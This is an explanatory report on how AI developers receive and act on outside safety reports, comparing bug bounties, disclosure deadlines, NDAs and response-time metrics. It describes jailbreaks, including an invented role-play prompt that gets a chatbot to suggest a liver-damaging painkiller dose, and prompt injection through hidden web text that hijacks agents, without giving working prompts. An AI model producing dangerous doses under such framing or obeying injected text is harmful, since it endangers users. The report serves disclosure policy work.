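# How AI developers respond to outside safety reports, and how to measure it

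## What happens to a safety report sent to an AI developer?

AI developers release models with safety problems they have missed, and people outside the company find some of them. A developer is a company that builds and offers a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. A reporter is anyone who tells the developer about such a problem, and a reporting channel is any route they can use to do so. Most of the procedure for handling reports comes from software security, where companies have spent about thirty years learning to work with outsiders who find security flaws in their products (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024). AI developers have adopted much of the vocabulary and many of the tools, but the problems reported to them are often different from software security flaws.

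### Flaws, incidents, hazards and jailbreaks

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. Mira, a hospital pharmacist, uses a chatbot that normally refuses to suggest more than the labelled maximum dose of a common painkiller. She asks it to play a doctor in a television drama and mentions her own bad back, and it suggests a dose high enough to damage the liver. She repeats this forty times, and the chatbot suggests the dangerous dose fourteen times.

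Mira has found a flaw. *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting form (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. A flaw need not have harmed anyone. If a user takes the dose and ends up in hospital, that event is an incident. *FLARE-AI* counts real-world policy violations as incidents, as well as harm and loss, whereas the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* limits the term to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. One recipient might therefore log Mira's forty answers as a hazard and another as an incident. From here on, this report uses "incident"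 in *FLARE-AI*'s wider sense.

The television-drama wording is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. If the same wording also got the model to help with, say, weapons and fraud, it would be a universal jailbreak.

CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency and four partner organisations, describes a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit. A flaw, by contrast, doesn't need anyone to exploit it. For example, a person in pain who likes television dramas could stumble on Mira's. An incident is an event, while a vulnerability can sit in a product for years without causing one. Hazards and vulnerabilities are harder to tell apart. Longpre and colleagues give both words the same core definition, conditions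 that may lead to an incident, and distinguish them by who uses them. Safety engineers say "hazard" and security staff say "vulnerability". A jailbreak is closer to an attack technique than to a weakness, and it works on behaviour that the model learned in training, so there is usually no faulty line of code to correct.

AI flaws can also be intermittent. Mira's appeared in 35% of attempts, and Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* therefore recommends that reports state how often the bad output occurs. The paper adds that a weakness in one model is often present in similar models from other companies. Sometimes it is unclear who should fix a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed vulnerability reports between finders and vendors since 1988, met this problem with a weakness common to all classifiers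 trained by gradient descent, a standard way of fitting a model to data. The inventors of the algorithm could not repair other people's products, and it was hard even to tell which products contained such a classifier, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017).

### Where a reporter can send it

- A security bug bounty pays outsiders for valid vulnerabilities, often through a hosting platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Its natural users are professional bug hunters. Developers often restrict these programmes to security, according to Longpre and Appel, and Mira's finding would probably fall outside.
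- A safety bug bounty pays for misuse and safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) opened one to the public in March. It suits AI researchers and people who test safeguards for a living or a hobby.
- An email address is open to anyone, including academics and journalists who have no account on a bounty platform. It gives the reporter no easy way to stay anonymous or follow the case, and it gives the developer no help with sorting.
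- An in-product flag is a button or short form for ordinary users. Few of them will know that any other channel exists.
- A government portal takes the report to a public authority. CISA's form for security incidents has 18 to 20 required fields, against four on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, so it fits an organisation with security staff better than a person with a screenshot.
- A coordinator such as CERT/CC stands between the two sides. Reporters turn to one when a developer does not answer, or when a flaw affects several developers at once. It may say no: CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* lists low severity and shortage of staff time among the reasons for declining a valid report.

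A newcomer cannot easily see the consequences of this choice. For example, only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accepted anonymous reports. Some reporters skip the channels altogether. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre described flaws as either going quietly to a developer by email and never surfacing again, or going straight onto social media, but neither route guarantees a fix.

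### One report, from submission to publication

Mira picks the developer's safety email address, because the bounty pages cover security and the in-product flag has room for only one sentence. She gives the model and version, the times, the full prompts, the policy she thinks the answers break, her count of fourteen in forty, and her intention to publish after 90 days. Many reports contain less detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, version, access route and location, yet most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Some evidence is dangerous to send. Even possessing sexual images of children, for example, may be a crime. The record of this stage is a dated message or a ticket number, but a reporter who uses an in-product flag may have no record.

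A minute later Mira receives an automated acknowledgement, which confirms that the message arrived but not that anyone has read it. CISA and its partners suggest contacting a reporter within a set time, such as two to three business days. They also advise against handling reports through customer support, where staff may overlook, undervalue or accidentally disclose them.

Triage comes on day 4. An analyst has to check that the problem is real, judge how serious it is and find the right team. A real problem can be hard to confirm because AI flaws don't appear every time. If the analyst tries Mira's prompt three times, the chance of getting three harmless answers is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 27%, and an honest analyst might then write "could not reproduce". The analyst might also decide the report is a duplicate or out of scope. OpenAI's safety bounty, for instance, excludes jailbreaks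 that only produce rude language or facts anyone can find with a search engine, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The analyst should record notes on the attempts, a severity rating and the name of an owner in the developer's internal tracker, which Mira cannot see.

Mira's analyst is persistent and reproduces the flaw. On day 10 the safety team decides to fix it, and on day 11 someone writes to tell Mira. Rejecting the report or accepting the risk would also have counted as a decision, if someone recorded the outcome, the date and the reason. It would have been worse for the team to make no decision and leave the ticket open with nobody responsible for it.

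A report can stall when the safety team cannot change the model and the engineers who can are busy with a launch. It then needs to be escalated to someone with authority over both groups. CISA and its partners recommend setting escalation paths in advance, up to senior executives, for reports that demand immediate attention. A reporter who hears nothing can also escalate outside the company, by publishing after giving notice or by asking CERT/CC for help reaching the vendor. Internal escalation leaves a hand-off note, and external escalation leaves a second case file with its own dates.

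On day 41 the engineers add a filter that catches dangerous doses. They could instead have retrained the model or withdrawn the role-play feature, but any of these fixes can be incomplete. The filter may catch a dangerous dose when the model plays a television doctor but miss it when the model plays a doctor in a novel. It may also cover the website but not the versions that other companies have built into their own products. CISA and its partners tell suppliers to look for other weaknesses of the same class, which for Mira's flaw would mean checking other drugs and other fictional settings. The record of this step is a change log entry with a date and a model version.

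The engineers then retest with Mira's prompt and several variants, find that the novel still works, and correct the filter on day 58. A good retest also involves the reporter, and the CISA guide advises sharing the fix with the person who found the problem. A flaw that still appeared 5% of the time would be missed in forty runs about one time in eight, so the record should include the number of runs, the prompts used and the version tested.

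Notifying the reporter is the stage that takes the least work, and it is easy to forget. Mira hears on day 63 what has changed and can check it herself. If nobody had written to her, she would have had to guess from the chatbot's behaviour whether the developer had acted on her report or just released a new model that happened to answer differently.

On day 90 Mira publishes her account, the only record of the case open to everyone. In software security, the vendor would normally issue an advisory too, under a public catalogue number. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Mira's developer has a fix, but the same wording may still work on models from companies she never contacted, a risk that is greater for AI than for most software. She might reasonably describe the flaw and withhold the exact prompt.

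### Why 90 days?

Mira followed coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling the maker privately and publishing later, at an agreed time or after a deadline. Immediate publication can reveal a weakness to attackers before users have any protection. With private notice and no deadline, a fix may be slow or never come. Google's vulnerability-hunting team, Google Project Zero (2019), reports that its researchers let vendors set the timing for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the same bug, and attackers regularly do. CERT/CC (2000) announced an early deadline policy, under which it would publish 45 days after the first report from October 2000, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. The current edition of CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds that researchers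 who see no responsible route to disclosure often feel forced to go public to coerce the vendor. Project Zero chose a 90-day deadline, which became a common reference point.

A deadline gives the vendor a reason to fix a weakness before it is published, and the reporter need not judge whether each excuse is genuine. Without one, a vendor loses nothing by doing nothing, and the reporter can only plead or threaten. Of 1,927 issues that Google Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, and 60 became public without a patch. Project Zero also publishes the details when a vendor declines to fix a bug, so vendors can't avoid publication by refusing. These figures probably overstate the benefit of deadlines somewhat, because few reporters have Google's reputation, and Project Zero itself says that some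 vendors moved its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. Deadlines are now getting shorter because AI helps attackers find the same bugs sooner. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero will publish 90 days after a report regardless of any fix, then after 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, for bugs that the company reports to others from January 2027.

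### Responsiveness and closure

Mira's case can be assessed for both responsiveness and closure. Responsiveness is whether and when anyone answered. The automatic acknowledgement came after one minute, and the substantive response, the first message to show that a person had assessed the report, came on day 11. Closure is whether the developer reached a decision on the report and carried it out. The developer made its decision on day 10 and had a working fix on day 58.

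If the case had stopped on day 11, Mira would have had an instant acknowledgement and a courteous, well-informed reply within two weeks, and the channel would have scored highly in a survey of reporters. But the chatbot would have gone on recommending the dangerous dose. The opposite can happen with an in-product flag. Thousands of users press the button and none hears back, so responsiveness is close to zero, but the developer uses the flags to train the behaviour out of its next model.

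A developer can close every report within a week by rejecting them all, so a closure rate means little without the outcomes and the reasons for them. Users may also still be exposed to a problem that the developer has marked "fixed". Willis (2025) made this point about phones and computers, where a patch passes from a component maker to a device maker and protects nobody until the owner installs it. A developer that hosts its own chatbot can update it for everyone at once, but another company's pharmacy app, built on an older version of the model, may keep showing users the dangerous dose after the developer marks Mira's ticket "fixed".

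## What do developers promise to people who report problems?

Mira's developer sent its first real answer on day 11. Whether that was late depends on what the company had promised. OpenAI and Anthropic publish response times for security reports, but these don't cover reports like hers.

### Joint pledges

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. They include a pledge on vulnerability reports from third parties, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). In August 2024, more than a year later, Axios reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic was about to test an invitation-only programme that would pay researchers for finding universal jailbreaks. It presented the programme as in line with the White House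 commitments and the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process.

It is hard to say how much effect the pledges had. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that seven AI companies made AI-related changes to their rules for outside reports in 2023 and at least twenty did so in 2024, which fits the timing of the pledges. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and jailbreaks became a popular subject on social media soon afterwards, so companies had other reasons to act. Of the nine companies whose policies did most to encourage AI reports, three told researchers they followed frameworks such as the White House commitments or the Hiroshima code.

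Companies made further pledges at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades leading developers, describes these pledges as promises to develop safety frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. A safety framework governs how a company manages its own risks, so it offers little direct help to an outsider reporting a problem. Companies can also withdraw voluntary pledges. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits.

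A reporter who wants to know when to expect an answer therefore has to look at the company's own policy.

### Three business days, for security reports

OpenAI and Anthropic make similar promises to people who report security vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it will acknowledge a report within three business days, both in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, and in the May 2026 rules of its public bug bounty. In its policy on assigning numbers in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) says it "will aim to" do the same.

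The automatic email that Mira received after one minute would have met the three-day promise. Neither company sets a deadline for a decision. Anthropic promises to evaluate findings "promptly" and to use its best efforts to keep the reporter updated. OpenAI promises to share progress when there is "noteworthy information to share", and it decides what is noteworthy.

Both companies also exclude problems with their models' behaviour from these security channels. Anthropic puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope in its bounty rules and asks people to email them to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com, with enough detail to replicate the problem. It gives no response time for that address. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives a different address, usersafety@anthropic.com, so a new reporter may not know which one to use. The three-day promise in that policy probably doesn't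 cover these reports, although it refers to a "submission", because Anthropic makes the promise to people who report technical vulnerabilities and lists red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models among the exclusions. OpenAI tells reporters to send AI safety issues through "dedicated channels", which its CVE policy does not name.

Each company has since added a programme for some model problems. OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to help with cyberattacks. The table compares the terms.

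| Channel | Acknowledgement | Decision | Publication | Protection from legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security reports | Aims for 3 business days | No time set | On a timeline arranged after a fix | None in the disclosure policy, which refers reporters to the bounty rules |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | No time in the launch announcement | No time in the launch announcement | No mention in the launch announcement | No mention in the launch announcement |
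| Anthropic, security reports | Within 3 business days | "Promptly" | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Yes, if Anthropic judges that the reporter acted in good faith |
| Anthropic, model-safety email | No time set | No time set | No separate terms | Doubtful, because the promise is for security research |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | No time in the launch announcement | No time set, but fixes for the most severe class start as soon as Anthropic confirms the severity | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | No mention in the launch announcement |

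Mira planned to publish after 90 days, which could have got her into trouble under either Anthropic's or OpenAI's security terms. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them not to reveal that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission. Its rules refer to the general disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, the platform that hosts its bounty, but set no date of their own after which a reporter may publish without permission. Anthropic does set a publication deadline when it finds bugs in other people's software. OpenAI asks reporters to stay silent while it works on a fix and offers to arrange a publication date afterwards, so a reporter whose flaw is never fixed has no date for publication.

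Anthropic is more generous about telling other companies. It lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities elsewhere and promises never to restrict them from doing so.

Under its safe harbour, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its policy, but it alone decides whether the reporter acted in good faith. Reporters must obey all applicable laws, must not live in a country under US sanctions, and must not make threats or demand payment. Mira ran a jailbreak forty times. The policy does not cover adversarial testing of models, so she could not be sure that the promise protected her. The promise also does not mention suspending her account, which is probably a more realistic worry for a hospital pharmacist than a lawsuit.

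Some of the detailed terms affect when a report is closed. Until May 2026, Anthropic ran a separate unpaid disclosure programme, in which it promised best efforts to "confirm our remediation strategy within an established timeline". On 7 May it closed that programme to new reports and sent reporters to the paid bounty, whose rules lack that phrase. In the bounty rules, Anthropic warns researchers that it is working on a general repair for flaws that bypass the permission prompt in its coding tool, Claude Code, and will probably close new reports of these flaws as duplicates if the repair should cover them. This is a sensible way to handle many similar reports, but it means Anthropic can close a report before anyone has fixed the flaw.

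OpenAI's policy on the CVE catalogue limits what the public can see afterwards. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers. A security flaw it repaired in the hosted version of ChatGPT would therefore usually leave no entry in the catalogue. A jailbreak would leave none either, because the policy excludes model behaviour.

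### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Huawei

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content from their vulnerability programmes, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. They know the reporting channels well, but they are also campaigning to change them.

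Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". They received no acknowledgement and had no way to track what happened next. Google also has a form for content that is illegal in the user's country, where it warns that sending the form "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Both tools are for flagging a particular answer, so someone with a method that works across hundreds of questions has nowhere to explain it. Google also runs a separate reward programme for abuse risks, which Piao and colleagues count as a dedicated AI channel, but it rejects ordinary jailbreaks.

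SpaceXAI tells reporters to send model issues to safety@x.ai rather than to its bug bounty program. Meta's policy is less clear. The Future of Life Institute praises Meta because its bug bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks. Both could be right if Meta pays for reports of some severe risks and rejects most jailbreaks, but someone with a dangerous jailbreak would need to know which description applies before reporting it.

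Microsoft gives more detail about AI vulnerabilities than most companies. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other company they studied, mostly to adjust rewards. They also found that it published a severity table just for AI systems. One class in its policy covers inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Mira's flaw would not fit that class, however harmful the answer was, because it appeared in only 35% of attempts.

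The disclosure policy of Huawei, a Chinese developer, did not mention AI when Piao and colleagues collected it in 2025. Someone could still have reported a problem with a model to Huawei, but would have had no guidance on whether the company wanted such reports or what would happen to them.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

Between OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI has the broader paid programme for reporting problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI lists three areas. The largest is the behaviour of AI agents, which take actions such as browsing or sending messages for a user. For example, an attacker might hide text on a web page that makes someone's agent leak private information. The other two areas are leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning, and ways of getting around account controls such as bans.

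For attacks that hijack an agent through hidden text, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This threshold makes triage much easier, but it excludes attacks that succeed 20% of the time, which may be often enough for an attacker who can retry freely.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Mira's report might qualify, because her flaw could send someone to hospital and a filter for dangerous doses is a fairly discrete remedy. But her television-drama prompt is a jailbreak, and an analyst could reject the report on that ground without reading further. She couldn't know the outcome in advance, and the launch announcement gives no date by which she would find out.

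OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports between their two bounties. That should help people who report to the wrong one, although a report can also stall in the transfer. Bugcrowd hosts both programmes, and the security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the launch of the safety bounty, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is about twelve a month, which is evidence that the security channel produces decisions. But the figure includes only successful reports and doesn't show how many people submitted reports or how long they waited.

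### Biology bounties and non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic run restricted programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI invites researchers to apply to private campaigns, such as those on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. The programme started with researchers from an earlier bounty.

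Participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, Anthropic forbids participants to tell anyone outside the programme about a jailbreak or vulnerability unless it expressly agrees, even after the problem has been fixed. OpenAI states, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

Some secrecy is justified, because if a researcher posts a working biology jailbreak, no later patch can take back the answers people have already collected with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the agreements have no end date. They argue that binding researchers after the danger has passed protects the company's reputation more than the public. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and let them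 tell governments and other affected developers.

Their case is strongest for letting researchers warn other developers. Under the current terms, a researcher who has reported a universal jailbreak to one company may not be free to warn the next, even if it works there too. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, can share the information under an agreement the Forum arranged, but the researcher can't check whether they have. The case for publishing after a fix is less clear. A repaired jailbreak may still work in a slightly different form, as Mira's did, so publishing after a fix isn't always safe. Publishing only a general description, without the prompts, would avoid most of that risk.

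The agreements also make it harder to find out how well developers respond. OpenAI's terms cover "communications" as well as findings, so a participant who waited four months for an answer could not say so in public. Outsiders are therefore least likely to learn the response times for the most serious reports.

NDAs may put off some people who could help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. These comments show that some people object, but not how many skilled researchers stay away.

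However, Anthropic invites anyone to report jailbreaks by email, and its request doesn't mention an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside these bounties has nowhere to take a biology jailbreak safely. The email route does lack a response time, clear legal protection and a reward.

### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

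Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks very differently. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 the same day. The programme was open by the time Anthropic published more detail on its safeguards in July.

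Anyone can submit to this Anthropic programme without an NDA, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Researchers may publish once they coordinate the timing with Anthropic, and the terms explicitly allow them to report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. The terms are close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for biology, so Anthropic evidently considers such terms workable for at least one dangerous subject.

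Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that government pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains the difference, and the timing supports them. Different traditions may also explain it. Security researchers have long published what they find, and a company that wants their help has to respect that, whereas biology has no comparable tradition of publishing weaknesses.

The programme comes with the nearest thing to a deadline for fixing a jailbreak in either company's published terms. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. For the most severe class on a draft severity scale, it promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity", but it set no limit on how long confirmation may take. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems.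 The announcement gives no timeframe for less severe jailbreaks, which will be nearly all of them.

### What 264 companies put in their policies

OpenAI and Anthropic are not typical AI developers. Piao and colleagues merged nine lists of AI products from the market research firm Gartner into a list of 264 companies, including model developers, makers of AI applications and suppliers of tools for building AI. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in security.txt files (standard files in which websites give their security contacts), on bounty platforms and through ordinary web searches, then checked the results against the companies' own sites.

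The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and 21 companies gave only an email address or similar contact. The researchers may have missed some channels, but an ordinary user who has just seen a dangerous answer probably won't find a channel that three people searching systematically could not. Only 8% of model developers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning.

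Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Those 48 policies were more complete than the rest:

| | Policies that mention AI | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Service commitment, such as a response time | 65% | 31% |
| Safe harbour | 67% | 18% |
| List of ineligible vulnerabilities | 79% | 41% |

A company that has thought about AI reports has probably thought about its whole reporting process, which would explain the pattern even if AI had little to do with it. The 65% figure also includes vague promises. The researchers counted any policy with a section on response or resolution times, and the wording ranged from "within 90 days" to "we will get back to you as soon as possible". Even with the vague promises included, the percentages imply that at most about a quarter of the 264 companies made any such commitment.

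A policy can also mention AI in order to exclude it. Piao and colleagues found that only three of eleven mentions of jailbreaks made them eligible, as did one of seven for hallucinations and ten of 22 for harmful or insecure output. But every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it, and ten of fourteen accepted prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes over a model's instructions. A company can therefore promise an answer within three days but exclude the problem that a safety reporter has found, as Anthropic does. Such a company would count towards the 65%, but its promise would not help Mira.

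The problems companies accept reports about also differ from the ones that become public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues matched to companies in their sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. The incident figures come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so they probably exaggerate the share of problems that make good stories, but this bias is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

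Developers may do more or less than their policies promise. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection, even though its policy did not mention AI. The researchers also could not see inside private bounties. They collected the policies in 2025 and recorded OpenAI as offering only an unpaid side channel for AI issues, which stopped being true when it opened the Safety Bug Bounty.

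### Grades for bug bounties and incident response

The Future of Life Institute tries to compare developers directly. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Two of the index's 37 indicators are especially relevant to outside reports.

One indicator in the index covers whether a developer offers structured incentives for finding and disclosing safety problems in its models' behaviour. It is one of six indicators for risk assessment, an area in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index publishes only a grade for the whole area, and each expert could weight the indicators freely, so readers cannot tell how much a company's bounty contributed. Google DeepMind received the same grade as Anthropic and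 OpenAI, which pay for biology jailbreaks, although Google excludes jailbreaks from its own programmes.

The other indicator, new in this edition, covers major safety incidents and how the company responded to each. It belongs to the area of current harms, where Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C-, Meta and DeepSeek a D-, and xAI and Mistral an F. Four of the nine indicators in that area are scores on safety benchmarks, so a company could get a good grade in the area and still respond badly to incidents. The indicator also relies on publicly reported incidents. If a developer ignores an email about a dangerous flaw and the sender never makes it public, the experts can't grade the developer's response. The index separately credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but the company received an F for risk assessment.

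The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it depends mainly on what companies publish, that only five of the nine answered its survey, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also stopped collecting evidence four weeks before Anthropic announced the cyber jailbreak programme, so the grades don't reflect the most open terms that either Anthropic or OpenAI has offered for jailbreaks. Even an up-to-date index of this kind would give equal credit to two companies with the same published policy if one answers every report within a day and the other never reads any. Telling them apart would require the dates when reports arrived, when the company replied and when fixes went live.

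## How are response time and closure measured?

Anyone who knows the dates of reports, replies and fixes can calculate how quickly a developer deals with reports. The result depends on when the clock starts, what stops it and which reports count. Nearly every measure in the table starts the clock when a report arrives, because that is when the reporter starts waiting.

| Measure | Start | Stop | Denominator |
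|---|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | Report arrives | Developer confirms receipt, by hand or automatically | All reports |
| Time to substantive response | Report arrives | Developer tells the reporter what it decided after someone assessed the report | All reports |
| Time to triage decision | Report arrives | Staff record whether the report is valid, how serious it is and who will handle it | All reports |
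| Time to mitigation | Report arrives | First change that reduces the risk to users goes live | Valid reports |
| Time to closure | Report arrives | Staff record a final outcome | All reports |
| Share answered | Report arrives | Substantive response within 30 days | Reports at least 30 days old |
| Share closed, by outcome | Report arrives | Each final outcome within 90 days | Reports at least 90 days old |
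| Share reopened | Report closes | Same problem returns within 90 days, in the old report or a new one | Reports closed at least 90 days ago |
| Share escalated | Report arrives | Someone takes the report to a higher authority within 90 days | Reports at least 90 days old |

A developer could choose limits other than 30 and 90 days, as long as it chooses them before seeing the results.

In Mira's case, the first mitigation came on day 41, and the team closed the case on day 58. If the team had closed it on day 41, the report would have counted as reopened after the retest failed.

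Time to mitigation needs to be measured separately because users are at risk until a fix is live, regardless of the ticket's status. The software company GitLab does this for its own outages. In GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, the main target is time to mitigation, and the company ignores any delay between resolving an incident and closing it, which it calls "a process artifact".

The choice of what to count can matter as much as how time is measured. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 53 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools. Maintainers responded to 50 of them, or 94%. The study sorts the cases into 33 high-priority mitigations, eight low-priority mitigations, nine responses with no mitigation and three with no response. More than a fifth of the vulnerabilities therefore had no mitigation,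 which the response rate doesn't show.

### What HackerOne and Bugcrowd display

HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's public bounty, and Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's, both calculate response times automatically, but they use different clocks.

HackerOne's *Response Efficiency Dashboard* defines the first response as the first public activity on a report, such as a comment or a change of severity. The time to triage ends when the report enters the "triaged" state, and the time to close ends when it is marked resolved, informative, not applicable, duplicate or spam. Time to close therefore doesn't distinguish fixing a flaw from dismissing the report as spam.

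Companies can see both medians and averages on their dashboards. According to HackerOne's *Program Metrics*, the public sees only averages over the last 90 days, and each company chooses which ones to display. A "response efficiency" percentage also shows the share of recent reports that met their targets for first response and triage. Under HackerOne's *Response Target Indicators*, 75% or more earns a green mark and less than 25% a red one. An overdue report lowers this percentage even if nobody ever answers it, which is an advantage over an average. But the percentage doesn't count fixes, so a company could keep its green mark without fixing anything.

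HackerOne's original limits also set no maximum time for resolution. *Healthy programs make for happy hackers. Introducing response SLAs* gave maximums of five business days for a first response and ten for triage, but only recommended 30 business days for resolution.

Bugcrowd expects companies to close a report within 14 days. The period starts when the company receives the report, after Bugcrowd has checked it. That check can take five days, or 48 hours for a critical report. Bugcrowd praised Fitbit for responding in less than one day, but someone reporting a flaw could have waited nearly six days for that response. In its advice to reporters, Bugcrowd also counts "unresolved" as a final status, so a company can meet the 14-day target by accepting that a flaw is real, before anyone has fixed it.

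According to its glossary of metrics, Bugcrowd starts counting time to resolve even later, when the company accepts a report, and records zero days if the company marks the report resolved directly after triage. If Mira had used Bugcrowd and her developer had accepted the report on day 10 and resolved it on day 58, the time to resolve would be 48 days. If the developer had instead left the report in triage until day 58 and then marked it resolved, the time would be zero, and the delay would appear only under a separate figure for review time.

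Some measures also exclude the time a company spends waiting for the reporter. This is fair to the company, but it can change the result a great deal. GitLab's *Metrics definitions* gives the example of a support ticket that took 53.5 hours from start to finish. The customer's waiting time was 41 hours and the support agent's working time was 13.5 hours. All three numbers are correct, and a company could present any of them as the time it took.

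### First responses without human attention

A developer can do well on time to first response before anyone has read the report. HackerOne sells a triage service in which an AI agent reviews each new report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. If the report looks worth checking, the agent posts a message saying that the report has been received and sent to the validation team. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, this message "counts toward the first response SLA", the time limit HackerOne promises its customer by contract. The limits in HackerOne's *Validation Goals & Service Level Agreements* range from 4 to 48 hours, so the agent can meet even the 4-hour limit before a person opens the report.

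Two developers that both use this agent would each have a time to first response of about ten minutes, even if an analyst read reports the next morning at one and three months later at the other.

The change also makes it hard to compare response times across years. An older help page, HackerOne's *Response Target Metrics*, did not count most automated actions as a first response. A company whose time has since fallen from two days to ten minutes may have only switched on the agent. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* still recommends a human response within three business days as the basic standard, and an automated acknowledgement does not meet it.

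It is less clear whether the agent can reject reports by itself. *How Hai Triage Works* says the agent can automatically close reports as duplicate, informative, spam or not applicable. But HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment* says a human must review and apply every recommendation. The two pages may describe different parts of the service, or one may be out of date.

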